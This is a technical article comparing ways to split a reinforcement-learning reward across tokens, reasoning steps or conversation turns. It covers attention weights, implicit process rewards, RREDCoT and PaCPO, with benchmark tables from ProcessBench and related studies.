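Developers often train a chatbot with a *reward model*, a network that learns from people's choices between answers and gives each complete answer a score R. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* splits this score using the attention weights αₜ that the reward model's last layer puts on each token. After rescaling, the weights add up to 1. The reward for token t is

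$$\hat r_t=\beta\,\alpha_t R\quad\text{plus } (1-\beta)R \text{ at the last token}$$

where β, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the score moves away from the end. The total is always exactly R, and the attention weights alone determine the split.

Attention weights are also never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the total. If one half of an answer adds 5 to the score and the other half subtracts 3, equal weights give each half +1. The paper acknowledges this limitation. *SCAR* (2025) criticises attention as a heuristic and instead splits the score by Shapley values, which can be negative.

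Potential-based shaping is supposed to keep the best policy the same, but here the potential of a half-finished answer depends on how the answer ends. Suppose β is 1 and the model can choose between two last sentences. The first gives the answer a score of 1 and receives half of the attention, while the second gives it a score of 1.1 but receives a fifth. The second has the higher total, but an algorithm such as PPO counts only the rewards from a choice onwards, so it compares 0.5 with 0.22 and favours the first. Liu and colleagues warned that rewards that depend on later steps can cause this kind of error.

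The experiments compared this split with the original score at the end and with equal shares for all tokens. The table shows the average reward during training:

| Task and model | Score at end | Equal shares | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries, GPT-J | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Single-turn dialogue, OpenLLaMA | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

On film reviews, attention helped but equal shares did not, so the placement of the reward seems to have mattered. In dialogue, equal shares produced most of the gain, which suggests that the main benefit came from getting some reward early. A language model judge preferred the dialogue model trained with attention to the one trained with the score at the end in 69% of comparisons, but that test did not include equal shares.

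### Token probabilities that add up to a score

A different construction builds the split into the reward model itself. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, define the score of a response y by comparing two language models, a trained one π_θ and a frozen reference π_ref:

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

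The log-probability of a text is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Each token's log-probability is its step reward, and adding these within a line of reasoning gives the reward for that line. Training uses only labels for whole responses, such as whether the final answer is right. The step rewards add up exactly to the score the model assigns, although that score may differ from the true one.

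Next-token probabilities must add up to 1, and this determines the split. Yuan and colleagues prove that the sum of the step rewards up to step t is

$$q_t=\beta\log\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\,\big|\,y_{\le t}\big]$$

where the average covers all the ways the reference model could finish the text. To see why, note that e^{r(y)/β} is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole response. Averaging over the reference model's continuations replaces its probabilities for the rest of the text with the trained model's, which add up to 1. Only the ratio for the text so far remains.

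If the scores of all possible responses are right, only one split into step rewards is therefore possible. An ordinary history-dependent model would still have one free number for every partial text. In practice, training covers a tiny fraction of possible responses, so the split also depends on the network's predictions for the rest.

Yuan and colleagues call qₜ a Q-value, but it is an ordinary average only when β is very large. When β is small, it is close to the score of the best possible continuation. Their experiments use β = 0.05. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, qₜ is then 0.97 when half of the continuations succeed, 0.77 when one in a hundred does, and 0 when none does. A mistake that cuts the chance of success from 50% to 1% lowers qₜ by only 0.20, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary average, so the rewards mainly penalize mistakes that make success impossible.

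The main alternative estimates each step's value by *resampling*. A model writes several continuations from the step, and a program checks their final answers. One rule labels the step good if any continuation succeeds, and another uses the share that succeed. The first rule is too generous, since with eight continuations that each have a 10% chance of success, it labels the step good 57% of the time. The second underestimates steps that the model is too weak to continue correctly. Yuan and colleagues argue that their estimate can reduce both errors because it lies between the two rules' estimates.

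An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model was trained on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. It was then used to choose the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions from each of three language models. Each solution's score was its lowest step reward.

| Method of choosing | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Implicit rewards, trained on pairs of right and wrong solutions | 50.4% |
| Implicit rewards, trained on single solutions | 48.4% |
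| Math-Shepherd, trained on resampled labels from the same data | 47.8% |
| Best of three published outcome reward models | 46.9% |
| Llama 3.1's token probabilities, with no extra training | 45.8% |

Math-Shepherd needed about 39 times as much computation for data and training as the single-solution version, so implicit rewards can substitute for resampling with far less computation. The comparison with outcome reward models is weaker because those models learned from different data. Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no improvement, but Yuan and colleagues caution that those labels are noisy and that a better method might still make use of them.

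### Redistributing credit within a chain of reasoning

*RREDCoT* applies RUDDER's idea to long chains of reasoning, using the language model itself as the predictor. It needs a reference answer y\* and a reference solution u\* for each problem. After every segment of reasoning, it asks how probable the model finds each of them. With x for the problem and u₁, …, u_T for the segments, the raw credit for segment t is

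$$\big[p(y^*\mid x,u_{\le t})-p(y^*\mid x,u_{<t})\big]+\big[p(u^*\mid x,u_{\le t})-p(u^*\mid x,u_{<t})\big]$$

The first difference measures how much closer the segment brings the model to answering correctly if it answers immediately. The second is a proxy for the value of further reasoning. Neither requires generating new text, but the estimate can miss progress towards a valid solution that differs from the reference.

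The method forms segments by splitting the text at markers such as line breaks, then merging neighbouring segments where the model's predictions had little uncertainty. The remaining boundaries are where the reasoning could have gone another way.

The method turns the raw credits into weights and multiplies the response's training signal by them. The weights must add up to 1 to preserve the total signal. The main experiment divided the credits by the sum of their absolute values, which gives weights that add up to 1 only if no credit is negative. For example, raw credits of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.3 are unchanged by this division and add up to 0.6, so the response keeps only 60% of its signal.

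Another problem can arise because many algorithms give wrong answers a negative training signal. Multiplying that signal by credits for approaching the right answer would punish the most helpful segments hardest. A smaller experiment avoided this by measuring progress towards the model's own answer. It also used a softmax, which makes all weights positive and keeps their sum at 1.

The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, for 500 steps on mathematics problems, with responses of up to 25,000 tokens. The comparison method was GRPO, which samples several responses to a problem, compares their scores, and gives every token in a response the same credit.

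| Accuracy on | Before training | GRPO | RREDCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.2% | 85.0% | 90.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 42.9% | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| AIME 2026 | 26.7% | 44.2% | 47.5% |
| Minerva | 90.6% | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| MATH500 | 78.1% | 80.4% | 82.3% |

RREDCoT did better than GRPO on four of the five tests. But an AIME set has only 30 problems, so the 5.8-point gain on AIME 2024 amounts to fewer than two problems. The two runs also appear to have used different scores, a right-or-wrong check for GRPO and the probability of the reference answer for RREDCoT, so the table doesn't show whether redistribution produced the whole gain.

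A more direct test compared the segment credits with estimates from resampling. The two correlated fairly well, especially late in the reasoning. Ranking segments by how much their removal changed the output's probability gave a different order, because this measures a segment's influence on the text rather than its contribution to the reward. Resampling up to 40 segments for each of 30 problems took 100 GPU-hours, so an estimate that needs less compute is attractive.

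### Finding the first wrong step

Agreement with resampling does not show that a person would find the same steps wrong. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise to mark the first wrong step in solutions from 12 language models. The researchers dropped about 30% of solutions because fewer than three annotators agreed. The final benchmark has 3,400 solutions.

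Annotators marked only the first error because later steps are hard to judge. If a solution finds x = 2 when x should be 3, the next line may follow correctly from the wrong value. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also defines step labels by the first error for this reason.

A scorer has to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one. A scorer that gets 80% of the first group right but only 20% of the second has an F1 score of 32, so it can't score well by flagging an error in every solution.

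*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) tested several methods that learn only from outcomes, including a new one that trains a reward model to predict its own final score after every token. This new method penalises the difference between each prediction and the final score, as RUDDER's extra loss does, and penalises jumps between neighbouring predictions. The table combines these results with those of Zheng and colleagues and a result from *SCAN* (2025) for another implicit model, EurusPRM-Stage1.

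| Scorer | Learned from | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, 8B | Outcomes | 24.7 |
| EurusPRM-Stage1, implicit rewards | Outcomes | 31.2 |
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | Resampled continuations | 31.5 |
| Implicit rewards, 8B | Outcomes | 43.2 |
| Nikulkov's method, 8B | Outcomes | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | Human step labels | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | Step labels | 78.3 |
| o1-mini, asked to find the error | No training for this test | 87.9 |

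The models differ in size and starting ability, so small gaps between rows mean little. The fairest comparison is between the implicit rewards in the fourth row and Nikulkov's method, which both use an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the same problems. Both do reasonably well on school mathematics, but on the hardest problems they score below 30, while the 72-billion-parameter model with step labels scores 71.

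Attention weights come last, which supports the earlier doubts about them as a measure of importance. The biggest problem for all these methods is that o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024, found errors better than any of the specialised scorers by reading the solution and looking for them.

Later work also favours step labels for this task. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that a model with large-scale step supervision performed best overall, while a model trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels had a very low F1. *PRMBench* (2025), a larger benchmark with 83,456 step labels, also found that existing reward models only partly detect reasoning errors.

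### When a wrong step leads to a right answer

Low F1 scores don't prove that these methods assign spurious credit, because a step can be wrong without lowering the chance of a right answer. Zheng and colleagues looked at solutions with correct final answers and counted how many contained a wrong step:

| Problems | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 3.5% |
| MATH, competition problems | 18.8% |
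| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH, the hardest set | 51.8% |

Suppose a model tries three small cases, then guesses a general formula without proving it. If the guess is right, the chance of a correct final answer might rise from 0.3 to 0.9. An optimal redistribution would assign the guess a reward of +0.6, but an annotator could mark it as the first error because it is unjustified. Both would be right by their own standards, because the redistribution measures the change in expected return while the annotator checks whether the reasoning is valid.

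Better credit assignment cannot remove this conflict. Any return-equivalent split ranks policies as the final-answer score does, so a model that guesses well still ranks above one that reasons carefully but succeeds less often. A developer who wants valid proofs has to change the score itself, for example by including a check of each step.

Resampling has the same limitation. Zheng and colleagues suggest it as one reason why Math-Shepherd did so much worse than a model of the same size trained on human labels. They also point out that a resampled label depends on the model that writes the continuations, since a strong model may recover from a mistake that would lead a weaker model to a wrong answer.

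### Agents that have to reach an agreement

Conversations between agents are another way to test step rewards, because a program can check the result. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* uses 180 scenarios in which two agents with private information agree on a plan. In one, Maya asks Leo for help with a presentation. Leo should review her slides if she can attend and present for her if she can't. Each scenario has two versions, or worlds, that differ in one private fact and have no correct plan in common.

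The method, PaCPO, asks the agent after each of its turns what plan it would record if the conversation ended there. It then checks the plans from both worlds in both worlds. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if the plan formed in world j works in world i, and 0 otherwise. The potential after a turn in world i is

$$\Phi_i=0.25\,M_{ii}+0.10\,d_i,\qquad d_i=M_{ii}-M_{i,1-i}$$

The term dᵢ is zero until the agent has the decisive fact in both worlds. The reward for each turn is the change in potential, and the last turn also receives the final score. Since the potential starts and ends at zero, the rewards in each conversation add up to exactly the final score.

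Suppose Leo first assumes that Maya will present, and then asks her. If she can attend, his guess already works, so in a fully successful conversation he earns 0.25 for the guess, 0.10 after her answer and 0.65 at the end. If she can't, he earns 0, 0.35 and 0.65. The question gets more credit when her answer changes his mind, but a lucky guess still gets 0.25.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and tested it on 240 tasks. A task counted as a success if the plan worked and the conversation supported it.

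| Training | Successes out of 240 |
|---|---|
| None | 49 |
| PPO, score at the end | 60 |
| GRPO, score at the end | 63 |
| PaCPO with its credit shuffled among turns | 63 |
| PaCPO | 68 |

Shuffling the credit is a good control because it gives the agent early rewards but puts them on the wrong turns. PaCPO's advantage over this control is the best direct evidence here that the placement of rewards matters in conversations, but the difference is only five tasks and could easily be due to chance. GRPO also covered only half as many training scenarios because it used more conversations for each.

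The gap was smaller when the agent talked to a copy of itself, with PaCPO succeeding in 28.3% of tasks and PPO in 27.2%. After separate training for a negotiation task, PaCPO reached agreement in 64.0% of 86 test dialogues and PPO in 60.5%, a difference of three dialogues. The methods GiGPO and GraphGPO compare steps taken from the same situation in different attempts. On the original test, both did slightly worse than GRPO, probably because free conversations rarely return to exactly the same situation.

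The study also gives reason to doubt ratings like the one GELI decomposes. Among conversations from 13 language models that a judge rated at least 8 out of 10 for reaching their goal, 36% failed the check. Even decomposing such a rating perfectly would train an agent towards pleasant conversations that end in unworkable plans.

### Does a plain outcome reward do as well?

In several of these comparisons, a plain outcome reward did nearly as well as step rewards. GRPO beat *RREDCoT* on one of five tests, and *RREDCoT* used 1.5 to 2 times as much computation. GRPO ran for 500 training steps, but with the same amount of computation it could have run for 750 to 1,000.

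Nikulkov reports the clearest tie. A language model acting as judge preferred the chatbot trained with the new reward model in 33.7% of comparisons and the one trained with an ordinary reward model in 34.3%. Both chatbots received their reward at the end, and the new model's intermediate predictions were used only to estimate values, which reduced noise and saved computation. Better intermediate predictions therefore did not produce a better chatbot, but the experiment did not test using them as step rewards.

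Good intermediate scores can be useful even if they don't improve the final policy. Implicit rewards can help choose among finished solutions, although Yuan and colleagues found that two of their four versions did worse at this than taking the most common answer. Intermediate scores can also be used to judge unfinished text, which an outcome reward cannot do. In Nikulkov's tests, ordinary reward models given only the first half of two responses picked the better response about 50% to 60% of the time. The new method raised this to 89% for the largest model, which is accurate enough to abandon many poor responses before generating the second half.

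The case for step rewards during training is strongest when responses are long. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* varied the length of the text in its film-review task. With a reward only at the end, training became unstable as reviews grew to 140–160 tokens, and many runs found a good policy and then lost it. Dividing the reward among the tokens kept training stable, whether the shares were set by attention weights or were equal. Giving some of the reward early was therefore enough for stability, even without knowing which tokens were responsible for it.
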